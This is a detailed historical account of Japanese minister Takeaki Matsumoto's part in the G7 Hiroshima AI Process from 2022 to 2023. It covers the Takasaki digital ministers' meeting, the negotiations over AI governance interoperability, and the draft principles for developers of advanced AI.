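# Takeaki Matsumoto and the Hiroshima AI Process, 2022 to 2024

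## The minister, the ministry and Japan's G7 presidency before Takasaki (November 2022 to April 2023)

Takeaki Matsumoto (1959–2026) was a Japanese politician who served twice as Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, from 21 November 2022 to 13 September 2023 and from 14 December 2023 to 1 October 2024. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) led the Hiroshima AI Process within the Japanese government. The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) ordered this series of talks on generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or other material on request) at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. Matsumoto was in office when the G7 governments first took up the subject. Junji Suzuki, who held the post between Matsumoto's two terms, was minister when the G7 adopted the final documents.

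### Career and appointment

Matsumoto's background was in banking, foreign affairs and party management. His official profile, Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *MATSUMOTO Takeaki*, lists a 1982 law degree from the University of Tokyo, a job at the Industrial Bank of Japan and a period as assistant to his father, Juro Matsumoto, who headed the Defense Agency. He entered the House of Representatives, the lower house of parliament, in June 2000 as a member of the Democratic Party of Japan. He became foreign minister in March 2011, two days before the earthquake and tsunami that led to the Fukushima nuclear disaster. He left the party in 2015 and joined the governing Liberal Democratic Party in September 2017.

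Prime Minister Fumio Kishida appointed Matsumoto internal affairs minister on 21 November 2022, the day after Minoru Terada resigned from the post over a political funds scandal. Terada was the third minister to leave the cabinet in a month. The Japan News' *Kishida replaces internal affairs minister, 3rd Cabinet member ousted in a month* (2022) gives two explanations for the choice, neither of which involves AI. Kishida publicly cited Matsumoto's cabinet experience and his party work on taxation, information and communications, digital policy and administrative reform. People close to Kishida added that Matsumoto had no ties to the Unification Church, a religious organization whose links with politicians had already led to another minister's departure.

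### The ministry and its earlier work on AI

MIC's responsibilities include local government, elections, fire fighting, telecommunications, broadcasting, the postal system and official statistics. It became involved in AI through telecommunications, because its officials expected AI to run over networks. One of them, Tsuchiya (2018), argued in the presentation *Towards AI Network Society* that services using AI would therefore cross national borders, so governments needed to discuss them internationally.

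MIC first tried to start that discussion in April 2016, the previous time Japan held the G7 presidency. At a meeting of G7 communications ministers in Takamatsu, Sanae Takaichi, then MIC minister, proposed common principles for AI development. MIC's handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, listed eight: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Accounts differ on how far the other ministers agreed. Tsuchiya writes that the participating countries agreed to the proposal, while The Japan Times (2016) reported that Takaichi described general support for further discussion. MIC's *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and Communications Technology* (2016) lists what the ministers agreed, but mentions AI only as something Japan proposed. The G7 probably agreed to discuss principles without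 adopting the ones Japan proposed.

MIC then gave the work to a panel of outside experts, the Conference toward AI Network Society. In July 2017 the panel published the Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions, as MIC announced in *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The draft kept the eight headings from Takamatsu and added a ninth, collaboration. Under this heading, developers should pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work with one another. Under transparency, they should pay attention to whether people can verify a system's inputs and outputs and explain its judgments. The panel wanted governments and companies to share the guidelines as non-binding "soft law". It also wanted to avoid placing an excessive burden on developers and to have the text revised as the technology changed.

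G7 ministers cited MIC's draft in an annex to their Turin declaration in September 2017, and the following month MIC helped the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) hold a conference on AI in Paris. The draft was one of 84 sets of AI principles collected in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), 88% of them issued after 2016. Four of the 84 came from Japan, compared with 20 from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, but the documents differed widely on what it required. By the time Matsumoto took office, it was therefore easy to agree on the names of principles but harder to decide what governments and companies would do about them.

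Within Japan, MIC also had a rival in the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which took the lead on domestic AI governance after 2019. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes AI expertise in the Japanese government as limited and confined to these two ministries. MIC had the longer record internationally, and Matsumoto inherited officials who had been arguing for shared, voluntary principles for more than six years.

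### The G7 presidency and its three host ministers

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. One member holds the presidency each calendar year, and its government sets the agenda, convenes meetings of ministers, prepares the first drafts of joint texts and chairs the negotiations over them. Every member has to accept the final wording.

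A declaration by G7 ministers is a political commitment that creates no legal duty for governments or companies. Its practical effect depends on whether governments write it into their own policies, officials turn it into a work programme, or the leaders take it up at their summit. The 2023 schedule allowed the leaders to do so, since the digital ministers met in Takasaki, Gunma Prefecture, on 29 and 30 April and the leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 May.

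Japan split the chair of the Takasaki meeting among three ministers: Matsumoto for MIC, Taro Kono for the Digital Agency and Yasutoshi Nishimura for METI. The Digital Agency, MIC and METI's *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting*, an outline for the public, lists six subjects:

- cross-border data flows
- secure digital infrastructure
- internet governance
- emerging technologies
- responsible AI and global AI governance
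- digital competition

No single ministry had authority over all six. In a welcome message for the meeting, Kono concentrated on "data free flow with trust", Japan's long-running proposal for letting data cross borders while protecting privacy and security. Matsumoto's message covered infrastructure, internet governance and AI. The same three bodies had already been representing Japan in a digital partnership with the European Union since May 2022, according to the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation. MIC was the ministry most closely involved in AI governance, but Matsumoto was one of three hosts, and METI had its own AI guidelines and an interest in the result.

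### Expert bodies, binding law and voluntary guidelines

The G7 has no secretariat of its own and relies on other organizations for expertise. On AI, these have mainly been the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The OECD is an intergovernmental organization in Paris that gathers data and develops policy standards for its mostly wealthy members. Its 2019 AI Principles overlap heavily with MIC's draft, including on transparency, security and accountability, and neither is legally binding. GPAI brings together governments, researchers, companies and civil society to carry out practical projects on responsible AI. It began in June 2020, after G7 summit declarations in 2019 and 2020, with Japan as a founding member (ITU Association of Japan, *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center*, 2025).

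GPAI opened its annual summit in Tokyo on the day Matsumoto took office. Two junior ministers, Yoshifumi Tsuge and Ayano Kunimitsu, represented MIC, and Japan became chair of the partnership for a year, according to MIC's *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022). For most of 2023, Japan presided over both the G7 and one of the two bodies the G7 would ask for help.

The main obstacle to a common G7 position was disagreement over whether to regulate AI through binding law. Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Washington think tank CSIS, described the division shortly before the Takasaki meeting in *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7 Presidency*. France, Germany and Italy would come under the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which sorted AI systems into four levels of risk and attached legal obligations to them. Canada had proposed a similar law, and both plans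 relied on binding rules with penalties. Japan and the United Kingdom preferred non-binding guidance, with legal duties only in particular sectors. The United States was closer to their position at the time, although a bill in Congress might have changed that.

Japan chose the voluntary route because legislation takes longer to change than the technology does, and because detailed obligations might discourage useful innovation, as MIC and METI (2026) still argue in *AI Guidelines for Business*. In 2021 METI had judged general binding requirements for AI unnecessary "at the moment". Voluntary guidelines often fail to reach smaller firms, and people who mean harm will ignore them, as the 2025 CSIS report acknowledges. The report suggests that they may work in Japan because most businesses there follow government guidance. If that is right, success in Japan is poor evidence that the same method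 would work across the G7.

Habuka thought the gap was narrower than it looked. Both groups of countries had similar aims and wanted developers of high-risk systems to assess impacts, keep records and inform users. That left room for interoperability of AI governance, in which different national rules work together without being identical. For example, a company might carry out one impact assessment or obtain one security certificate and use it in several countries. Most of the national rules did not yet exist, so Habuka considered it too early to settle the details and recommended that governments start by exchanging reports of incidents and good practice, then move on to common technical standards.

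Interoperability was a convenient goal for Japan. According to the CSIS report, Japan took an interest because it recognized that it could neither set standards through market power, as the United States could, nor lead global standard-setting, as the European Union could. As host, Japan also wanted both to agree, so it had little reason to ask either to give up its laws.

### How generative AI reached the agenda

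OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nine days after Matsumoto's appointment. At first, the release had little visible effect on his public statements. In the *2023 MIC Minister's New Year's Greeting*, Matsumoto (2023) mentioned AI once, between quantum communication and space development, in a list of technologies for research funding. He mentioned the G7 in connection with data flows. The greeting also had to cover mobile roaming, postal services and the public broadcaster, so it is weak evidence of his thinking, but it does suggest that in January MIC was not yet presenting AI rules as a main theme of the presidency.

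The message for the Takasaki meeting went further. Matsumoto (2023) listed responsible AI and global AI governance among the subjects for discussion and described two tasks: promoting interoperability between systems of AI governance that vary by country and region, and helping companies and other private bodies take part in writing international technical standards. Both are close to what Habuka had recommended. The message does not mention generative AI, which shows that AI governance had a place on the agenda that did not depend on chatbots. The message is undated, so it may have come before or after Matsumoto's first reported comments on ChatGPT.

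At a press conference on 7 April 2023, Matsumoto said that Japan "would like to lead the discussion" at the G7 meeting so that analysis and verification of AI could go ahead "under an international framework", The Japan Times reported. He acknowledged concerns about how abuse of the technology could affect society and about the collection of personal data. At a separate press conference, Kono said he hoped the G7 would send "a unified message".

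Italy, a G7 member, had acted alone a week earlier. Its data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT because it suspected OpenAI of illegally collecting large amounts of personal data. The European Union's AI Act was not yet in force, so the regulator relied on existing privacy law. Its legal powers allowed it to halt a service within one country, while a non-binding G7 text could at most encourage governments to respond in similar ways. Japan also had concerns, and its education ministry was planning guidelines on chatbots in schools. But in the remarks that The Japan Times quoted, Matsumoto did not propose a ban or a new law, or say what the international framework would be. His wording was close to MIC's position in 2016, when Takaichi asked the G7 to lead international discussions on AI. By April 2023, however, the subject was a product in wide public use, and the issue was more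 urgent.

On 19 April The Japan Times reported on a draft communiqué in which the ministers would call for faster research into generative AI and draw up an action plan on AI governance. The Japanese government was also considering the topic for the Hiroshima summit. A day later, the Yomiuri Shimbun's *G7 digital ministers to adopt action plan on AI* (2023) reported that the plan would be the digital ministers' first on AI. Countries would keep regulating under their own legal systems but aim for coherent governance by sharing technology and evaluation criteria, and they would ask the OECD and other organizations to analyse AI policies. These proposals added generative AI to the interoperability agenda in Matsumoto's message, but the delegations still had to settle the wording at Takasaki.

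By then, ministries other than MIC were also discussing generative AI. Nishimura told reporters on 21 April that it would naturally come up at the meeting, according to a transcript from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Three days later the government held the first meeting of its AI Strategy Team, a group of officials from across the ministries under Hideki Murai, an adviser to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *第1回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), record a 25-minute meeting with an agenda ranging from precautions for using ChatGPT to the state of preparations for the G7. They list Yoichi Iida, from MIC's international strategy bureau, as the one official attending to brief the others.

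## The Takasaki meeting of G7 digital ministers (29–30 April 2023)

Matsumoto, Kono and Nishimura co-hosted the Takasaki meeting, which all seven G7 governments and the European Union attended. The G7 (2023) declaration, adopted on 30 April, lists the guests as India, Indonesia, Ukraine and five international organizations, including the OECD and the United Nations.

Delegates varied in rank. Volker Wissing and Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital ministers of Germany and France, attended, as did Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission. Britain and Italy sent junior ministers, Paul Scully and Valentino Valentini. Kono met Nathaniel Fick, an ambassador at the US State Department, and Francis Bilodeau, a senior Canadian civil servant, according to the Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gumma* (2023).

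The published records do not make clear which of the three Japanese ministers chaired which session. The declaration lists all three as chairs of the whole meeting, and MIC's *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma*, part of a ministry white paper, lists them as co-chairs. Nishimura wrote beforehand that, as "one of chairs", he would lead the discussion on new forms of governance. He then proposed four points for debate on emerging technologies, according to METI's *“G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma” Held* (2023). Kono acted for all three ministries at the opening session, where he accepted a declaration from local high school students, according to Gunma Prefecture's *Ｇ７群馬高崎デジタル・技術大臣会合開催推進協議会通信* (2023). Matsumoto may well have chaired the AI session, since MIC had been involved in the subject longest, but there is no comparable evidence that he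 did.

### What the ministers agreed on AI

The declaration has 59 paragraphs, most of them on the six themes the hosts had announced, from data flows to digital competition. Paragraphs 39 to 48 deal with AI, and in paragraph 48 the ministers endorse an action plan, attached as Annex 5.

The ministers began the AI part by writing that the G7 had "initiated an international discussion on AI principles" in 2016 and so helped prepare the way for the OECD's 2019 principles. This refers to the Takamatsu meeting, so the G7 as a whole was now taking credit for a Japanese proposal.

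In paragraph 43, the ministers stressed the importance of "interoperability between AI governance frameworks" and accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". They expected governments to connect their different frameworks through "tools for trustworthy AI", a term covering laws, voluntary frameworks, technical standards and assurance techniques (ways of checking that a system works as its developer claims). They wrote that these tools could make assessments of AI systems comparable. They also promised to support the OECD's work on mapping where existing frameworks agree and differ.

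Two further paragraphs say that AI regulation should be "risk-based and forward-looking", leave room for AI development, and suit the sector and society in which people use a system. The European Union could see its draft AI Act, with its levels of risk, reflected in "risk-based", while Japan could point to the protection of innovation. Reuters led its report, which Atoll Times published as *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023), with the agreement on risk-based regulation. However, this wording does not oblige any member to pass AI regulations.

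The ministers wanted private companies to lead the drafting of technical standards within international standards organizations, with more help for small firms, start-ups and academics to take part. Work on standards was one of the two tasks Matsumoto had set out in his welcome message. The other was interoperability, which was the subject of the action plan.

The G7 action plan is only five paragraphs long. Under it, members would:

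- tell companies and other interested parties about work on international AI standards, help them contribute and encourage them to adopt the results
- try to hold a workshop or roundtable on risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes
- work with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO on ways to measure whether AI is trustworthy
- encourage developing and emerging economies to adopt the OECD principles

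The plan contains no deadlines or budget and assigns no tasks to individual governments. The workshop is its most specific item, and even there the members only "endeavor to promote dialogue". The plan mentions generative AI once, as an example of a topic for future cooperation.

The plan's English title varies between sources. The adopted title refers to interoperability "between tools for trustworthy AI", while the Cabinet Office slide *G７デジタル・技術大臣会合の閣僚宣言における「責任あるAIとAIガバナンス」のポイント* refers to interoperability "between AI governance frameworks". The slide's wording is more ambitious, because making whole regulatory systems work together is a bigger job than making tests or audits compatible. The slide may preserve a title from an earlier draft, or officials may have paraphrased.

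News reports also highlighted five principles for governing new technologies: the rule of law, due process, democracy, respect for human rights and using the opportunities of innovation. They come from paragraph 34 of the declaration, in the part on emerging technologies, and apply to AI as one technology among several. METI presented them as the "five principles of agile governance", though the ministers had not numbered them. Agile governance means that governments keep revising rules as technology changes. A task force of experts and business representatives had recommended this approach on 28 April, at a conference that METI held with the World Economic Forum. The principles therefore came more from Nishimura's ministry than from Matsumoto's.

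Generative AI has a paragraph of its own, 47. The ministers recognized a need to "take stock in the near term" of its opportunities and challenges, and planned further G7 discussions that "could include" five topics:

- governance
- intellectual property, including copyright
- transparency
- disinformation, including manipulation of information by foreign actors
- responsible use of the technology

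The OECD was to analyse the effects of policy, while GPAI would run practical projects. The commitment to hold talks was weaker than the Japanese summaries suggest. According to MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023), the ministers agreed to plan the talks "as soon as possible", but the declaration does not contain those words and gives no date for the talks. The mid-April draft that The Japan Times (2023) saw had called for faster research into generative AI, but the final AI paragraphs do not. Paragraph 47 still had the most direct consequences of anything in the AI part, because the G7 leaders took up its five topics when they ordered the Hiroshima AI Process three weeks later.

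### The dispute over consistent rules

The account of how the delegations negotiated this wording comes from one newspaper, the Yomiuri Shimbun, which obtained drafts in mid-April and spoke to unnamed sources. Asia News Network (2023) republished its article on 2 May. One person present said that every minister talked about AI, and another participant called the discussions "very intense".

The newspaper reported that a policy in the mid-April drafts, that G7 countries would aim for consistent AI rules, was dropped during drafting, as was a phrase about assessing and evaluating AI models under common standards. Its sources said that Europe had strongly resisted the policy on consistent rules. The article is less clear about who objected to common standards.

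Japan and the Europeans both worried about whose rules would become the shared ones. Some G7 members were moving quickly against ChatGPT, and Japan feared that excessive regulation would slow the technology down. Nishimura told reporters on 28 April that Japan hoped for "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all regulation", Reuters reported. A promise of consistency would have given Japan an argument against the strictest national measures. For the same reason, the Europeans apparently feared that Japan and the United States would use the promise to pull common rules towards their own lighter approach, making it harder for the European Union to impose tough ones.

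On 27 April, two days before the meeting, members of the European Parliament reached a preliminary agreement on a new draft of the AI Act, which included copyright provisions for generative AI. Vestager expected a political agreement on the law by the end of the year. If the European Union had accepted a G7 commitment to consistent rules that weekend, other governments could have cited it while the European law was still under negotiation.

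The newspaper also reported that the European Union tried at Takasaki to describe intergovernmental talks on AI rules as a "long-term goal". The delegations agreed instead, at Japan's initiative, to include the word "interoperability".

Parts of this account fit the public documents. The final declaration contains no commitment to consistent rules. Matsumoto had stated interoperability as an aim before the meeting, so the word was probably not invented at Takasaki to break a deadlock. Japan seems to have started with two aims, consistency and interoperability, and kept the one that Europe could accept. The European motive is less certain, because the article presents it as a belief and quotes no European official about it. In public, European delegates sounded satisfied. Vestager told Reuters that the G7's conclusions showed "we are definitely not alone in this", and Barrot said that innovation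 should continue within guardrails set by democracies.

The compromise left the G7 without a shared measure of whether an AI system is acceptable. If a Japanese company tests a model for errors and bias by a method that Japanese guidelines recommend, a European regulator has no agreed basis for accepting the results in place of its own test. The company may then have to test the model twice, the kind of duplication that interoperability was meant to reduce.

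MIC's own advisers raised this problem two months later. At a joint meeting of two expert panels on 28 June, a member, Endo, argued that systems could not be interoperable without a common yardstick, and asked whether Japan's planned revision of its AI guidelines would cover one. According to the minutes, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第 24 回）ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第 20 回）合同会議 議事概要* (2023), a ministry official, Takamura, agreed that the yardstick would have to be written down somewhere, but said that how much of it belonged in the guidelines was a separate question. Takamura noted that even the most innovation-friendly version of the European law called for outside bodies to certify high-risk systems, and for a CE mark, the label that shows a product meets European requirements. Voluntary Japanese guidelines, Takamura said, might not be able to match that technical detail. Endo was not satisfied and asked the ministry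 to state explicitly that a common yardstick was necessary.

Another member, Jitsuzumi, observed that Japan had only one vote in such bodies, while France, Germany and Italy acted together and, with the European Union, effectively had four. The G7 adopts texts by consensus rather than by vote, but the remark helps explain why Japan could not expect to isolate the Europeans on this subject.

Paragraph 43 still refers to "comparable assessment and evaluation of AI systems", and the action plan still provides for work on measurement with the OECD and others. But the G7 left it to slower bodies to develop a standard of measurement, and set no deadline.

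### Matsumoto's talks with other delegations

Matsumoto met several delegations separately between 28 and 30 April. MIC's *松本総務大臣のバイ会談の概要* lists talks with Britain, France, Germany, the European Union and India, and a planned meeting with Ukraine. It lists AI as a topic in two of them, with Barrot on 28 April and with Vestager on 30 April. Both entries read only "about AI", so they don't show whether Matsumoto discussed the disputed wording. Open RAN, an approach to mobile networks that lets operators combine equipment from different suppliers, is listed for four of the five completed meetings.

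Kono also exchanged views on generative AI with the Canadian, Italian and American representatives, none of whom is on Matsumoto's list, and raised AI with Vestager as well. His conversation with Bilodeau covered the ethical use of generative AI. METI's summary of its talks with Scully also mentions AI, as a field for industrial cooperation. On the published evidence, Kono discussed AI with more delegations than Matsumoto did.

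Matsumoto's meeting with Wissing produced a signed memorandum of cooperation between their ministries. MIC's *Signing of the Memorandum of Cooperation* (2023) dates it to 29 April, although a later MIC newsletter gives 30 April. The text, MIC's *Joint Working Plan* (2023), mainly covers telecommunications: resilient networks, 5G and its successors, and smart cities and factories. The ministries also agreed to share their experience of policies on illegal and harmful online material.

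In the one sentence on AI, the two ministries undertook to "drive discussions and other activities" on AI governance, based on a human-centric principle. This committed neither side to any particular rule and was compatible with both Germany's future obligations under the AI Act and Japan's voluntary approach. But it gave Matsumoto a written statement from one large EU member that it wanted international talks on AI governance to go ahead.

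### The press conference of 30 April

When the three chairs spoke to reporters after the meeting, Matsumoto stressed the need for further talks. "It's urgent to discuss generative AI, which is developing rapidly," he said, as Asia News Network reported. *G-7 digital ministers pledge to promote safe, ‘responsible AI’*, another Yomiuri group report, carried by The Spokesman-Review, says he described a shared view that countries should encourage the development and use of AI while recognizing "the need to establish appropriate rules". He did not explain in these remarks what appropriate rules would be, or whether they should be binding. As chair, he might have found it difficult to be more exact after a weekend of argument over that question.

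The Cabinet Office's *AIを巡る主な論点* summarizes his comments in three points. First, he said the G7 shared an understanding that interoperability of AI governance was important. Second, he said its members had discussed the opportunities and risks of generative AI and agreed to set up a forum for G7 talks on it promptly. Third, he said the G7 should speed up the discussion, show the direction it should take and send a strong message. His second point went further than the declaration by publicly treating the ministers' plan to convene talks as a firm and urgent agreement.

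Kono's statement in *April 30th Press Conference*, by contrast, is mostly about data free flow with trust and the agreement to create an international body, with a permanent secretariat, to put it into practice. He called generative AI a "global hot topic" and warned that a system that draws on false information can spread fake news, and that careless handling of data can expose people's private lives. He concluded that trusted data flows were "more important than ever".

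Both ministers saw risks in generative AI, but Kono cited them in support of a project that Japan had promoted since 2019, while Matsumoto asked for a new round of G7 talks on the technology itself. This difference matches their portfolios and need not reflect a disagreement. In the declaration, the G7 ministers left the next step to the heads of government, whom they encouraged to "take note of our discussions" at Hiroshima.

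## From the Hiroshima summit to the September ministers' meeting (May to September 2023)

The G7 leaders discussed generative AI on 19 May, the first day of the Hiroshima summit, at a working lunch of about 80 minutes that also covered the world economy and trade. Their instructions to ministers appeared the next day in paragraph 38 of the leaders' communiqué.

### The leaders' instructions

The leaders told "relevant ministers", without naming a minister or ministry, to establish the Hiroshima AI Process through a G7 working group, in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. They said the talks "could include" the five topics the ministers had listed at Takasaki, from governance to responsible use, in the same order.

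MIC later set paragraph 38 beside the Takasaki declaration in a slide presentation, and the two texts differ little. The ministers had referred to disinformation, including foreign manipulation, and the leaders made foreign manipulation the broader term. The leaders also kept the requests for policy analysis from the OECD and practical projects from GPAI. They repeated that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members", which preserved the Takasaki compromise on national rules.

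The main change was in the timing. The ministers had wanted to take stock of generative AI "in the near term", while the leaders wanted to do so "immediately". The leaders also set an ambiguous end-of-year deadline. In English, it seems to apply to the discussions, but in the government's provisional Japanese translation, it applies to setting up the process. Japan worked to a stricter version in a Japanese summary of the lunch, under which ministers were to start talks promptly and report the results within the year.

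In paragraph 38, the leaders asked only for discussions. They did not mention guiding principles for developers or a code of conduct, which became the main products of the process.

### The working group and its officials

Matsumoto announced the working group's first meeting at a press conference on 26 May. He said officials would consider intellectual property, disinformation and how to govern the technology, according to Komiya's (2023) Reuters report, *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*. The officials would ask the OECD for input and hoped to have suggestions ready for the leaders by the end of the year.

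The officials met on 30 May, ten days after the leaders issued the communiqué. MIC had set up the group with the Digital Agency and METI. According to 上河辺 (2023), in *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, its members were the national representatives who had handled AI in the preparatory meetings for Takasaki. So they probably already knew one another's objections to common rules.

Japan gave the group a summary of issues that its AI Strategy Council, a panel of experts attended by ministers, had just compiled. After the meeting, Japan sent the other members a questionnaire about their views on generative AI. Japan also had to answer the questionnaire, and the council discussed a draft reply on 26 June. The government did not publish the draft.

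Yoichi Iida of MIC reported on the talks to the other ministries. The Cabinet Office's *第6回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023) lists Iida among the presenters on 5 June, when MIC described the first working group to the AI Strategy Team. Iida was then a special researcher in the ministry's international strategy bureau and had become special negotiator by the end of the month.

On 28 June Iida explained the task to MIC's expert panels, whose minutes MIC published. Some members complained that the government was focusing too much on generative AI. Iida agreed that it was only one kind of AI, but said the leaders' "homework" was to reach a common G7 position on it. The G7 would not have time to work out how generative AI differed from older systems, so Iida expected that discussion to return to the OECD. Iida thought an agreement among G7 members alone would have little effect, so Japan would take it to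 the OECD, GPAI, South-East Asian countries and the Global South, starting with countries that shared democratic values.

The working group met again on 5 July. A week later, officials from across the government discussed the result and "Japan's stance" on the process, according to the Cabinet Office's *第 9 回 AI 戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), which does not describe the stance. Hideki Murai, the prime minister's adviser, led the meeting, and no minister attended.

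The remarks by Takamura of MIC at the 28 June meeting are the best published evidence of Japan's position. Takamura expected the G7 to agree on broad principles. The OECD would then revise its own principles, and Japan would publish guidelines on how it would apply both. These guidelines would be consistent with the two international texts but might differ from American or European rules. Takamura added that Japan could still pass binding laws where existing statutes fell short. The immediate aim was to publish something quickly, even if everyone then agreed that it needed more work.

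Japan was therefore asking its partners for less than it had at Takasaki, where it had first sought consistent rules. Under an agreement on principles, the European Union could still legislate, and Japan could decide later whether it needed legislation too.

### What Matsumoto told the AI Strategy Council

Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, led the AI Strategy Council, whose eight members included academics, a lawyer and company heads. Matsumoto attended all five of its meetings between May and September. Ministers usually made short opening statements before the experts spoke, so the minutes record prepared positions rather than exchanges between Matsumoto and the panel.

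Matsumoto submitted written remarks to the first meeting on 11 May, eight days before the summit. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, he considered it important, with any new technology, to promote its development, encourage its use and regulate it suitably. He also promised to set up the G7 forum on generative AI quickly and to lead its discussions.

On 26 May Matsumoto described the Hiroshima AI Process as a result of the agreement at Takasaki, according to the Cabinet Office's *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). He said that managing the risks of generative AI while promoting its use was important but not easy. He also argued that Japan needed to be able to do its own basic AI research, because a lack of knowledge about generative AI could weaken the country in other fields.

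Matsumoto's remarks of 26 June, recorded in the Cabinet Office's *第3回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), were mostly about procedure. He reported on the working group and asked the experts to help with Japan's answers to the questionnaire. He named responsible use of generative AI and interoperability of AI governance as aims of the process. He also said that one should first try a new technology, and that MIC would test generative AI on work such as writing the minutes of public meetings.

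On 4 August Matsumoto presented a schedule that the G7 members had agreed:

- an online ministers' meeting in about September, with an interim report
- an online meeting of G7 leaders in the autumn
- a high-level meeting in Kyoto on 9 October, during the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, to hear from other countries and the private sector
- a second ministers' meeting, followed by a report to the leaders before the end of the year

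Matsumoto asked the experts to help identify items that could become common principles, according to the Cabinet Office's *第4回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). This moved the work from surveying opinions to drafting rules. Sanae Takaichi, then science and technology minister, said the internal affairs minister played the central part in the process.

But Murai's office was also closely involved. Murai said the government would write a Japanese proposal for the interim report, taking account of the experts' comments, and warned that the government might have to be flexible in negotiations. He also announced a new team from several ministries to work on international AI strategy. The Cabinet Office withheld the draft outline shown to the council and the experts' comments on it.

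In the published minutes, Matsumoto never said whether the rules should be binding. Some experts, whom the minutes do not name, did address the question. On 11 May one member said that a simple choice between law and no law was unproductive. The member argued that a well-designed law against serious risks to human rights, security or democracy could help companies by making their obligations predictable, but that no law would solve everything. Another preferred to rely on existing statutes first and to use non-binding "soft law" wherever possible.

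At a meeting two weeks later, a member advised the government not to assume from the start that it needed strong regulation. The member said such rules would discourage legitimate uses without stopping misuse, and would hide the problems. The member wanted minimal new regulation and strict enforcement of existing laws. The member who had criticized the simple choice between law and no law said the government would need to consider how to make voluntary governance effective and how to decide which systems were high-risk.

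Most of this advice favoured a voluntary approach, at least to begin with. Matsumoto's phrase "suitable regulation" could cover either a voluntary approach or a law. This ambiguity was useful to him as chair because he needed the European Union's agreement, but it makes his own preference hard to establish.

### The OECD report on generative AI

In July and August, the OECD analysed the answers to Japan's questionnaire and turned them into a report for the ministers. The report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, covers how the technology had developed over time and across countries, and presents the results of the questionnaire. The OECD describes it as a snapshot of the first half of 2023.

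According to 上河辺, all the respondents named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion that comes with it as a risk of generative AI. Most also named infringement of intellectual property and threats to privacy. Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, later listed disinformation, copyright and privacy in the same order, followed by exaggerated bias and discrimination, in testimony to a parliamentary committee published by openparliament.ca.

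The result shows what a handful of governments were worried about, not how much harm each risk was causing. The leaders had also listed disinformation and intellectual property as topics before Japan sent out the questions, so it is not surprising that both came near the top. Even so, the exercise was useful for the negotiations, because a joint project on disinformation was unlikely to meet much resistance if every government had named it.

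### The ministers' meeting of 7 September

Matsumoto chaired the online meeting from 8 to 9 p.m. Japan time. The Cabinet Office summary lists representatives of the other six G7 countries, the European Union, the OECD and GPAI. The ministers adopted a joint statement, which MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting on Hiroshima AI* (2023) presents as the mid-term result of the process. Officials had almost certainly settled most of the statement beforehand, since an hour allowed the ten participants, including Japan, only about six minutes each.

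In the G7 (2023) statement, the ministers drew their shared concerns from the OECD report: transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy and personal data, fairness, and security and safety. The last three had not been among the leaders' five topics. The opportunities they listed were higher productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare, and help with the climate crisis.

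The ministers then turned to organizations developing "advanced AI systems", the G7's term for the most capable AI, including foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI. They outlined ten possible principles, under which developers would:

1. take appropriate safety measures and consider risks to society before releasing a system
2. try to find and reduce vulnerabilities after release
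3. publish a model's capabilities and limitations, and the uses for which it is and is not suitable
4. work towards sharing information responsibly with other developers, governments, civil society and academics
5. draw up and disclose plans for managing and reducing risks, including privacy and AI governance policies
6. invest in strong security, including protection against cyberattacks and threats from insiders
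7. develop and use watermarks or other techniques that let people identify AI-generated content
8. give priority to research and investment that reduce risks to society, the environment and safety
9. give priority to systems that address major world problems, such as the climate crisis, global health and education
10. help develop international technical standards and bring their systems into line with them

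The outline was much more specific than anything the ministers had agreed at Takasaki. The third principle, for example, is fairly easy to check, because a developer either publishes a model's limitations or does not. The first is harder to check because the ministers did not define "appropriate" safety measures. The outline would not require a developer to let outsiders test a system, or to hold back one that it could not make safe.

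The ministers also included no principle on copyright or personal data, although most governments had named both as risks. They wrote only that they would "continue to consider" these issues as part of the principles. Copyright was a difficult subject for Japan, whose law allows developers to train AI on protected works in many cases. Takamura had told MIC's experts in June that another government body was reviewing the limits of that exception.

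The principles were to form the basis of an international code of conduct for developers. The ministers called the code "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" because the technology was improving quickly. They accepted that each jurisdiction might apply the principles through law, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a combination. As at Takasaki, the European Union could keep its AI Act and Japan its guidelines, but both would now have a common list of subjects to cover.

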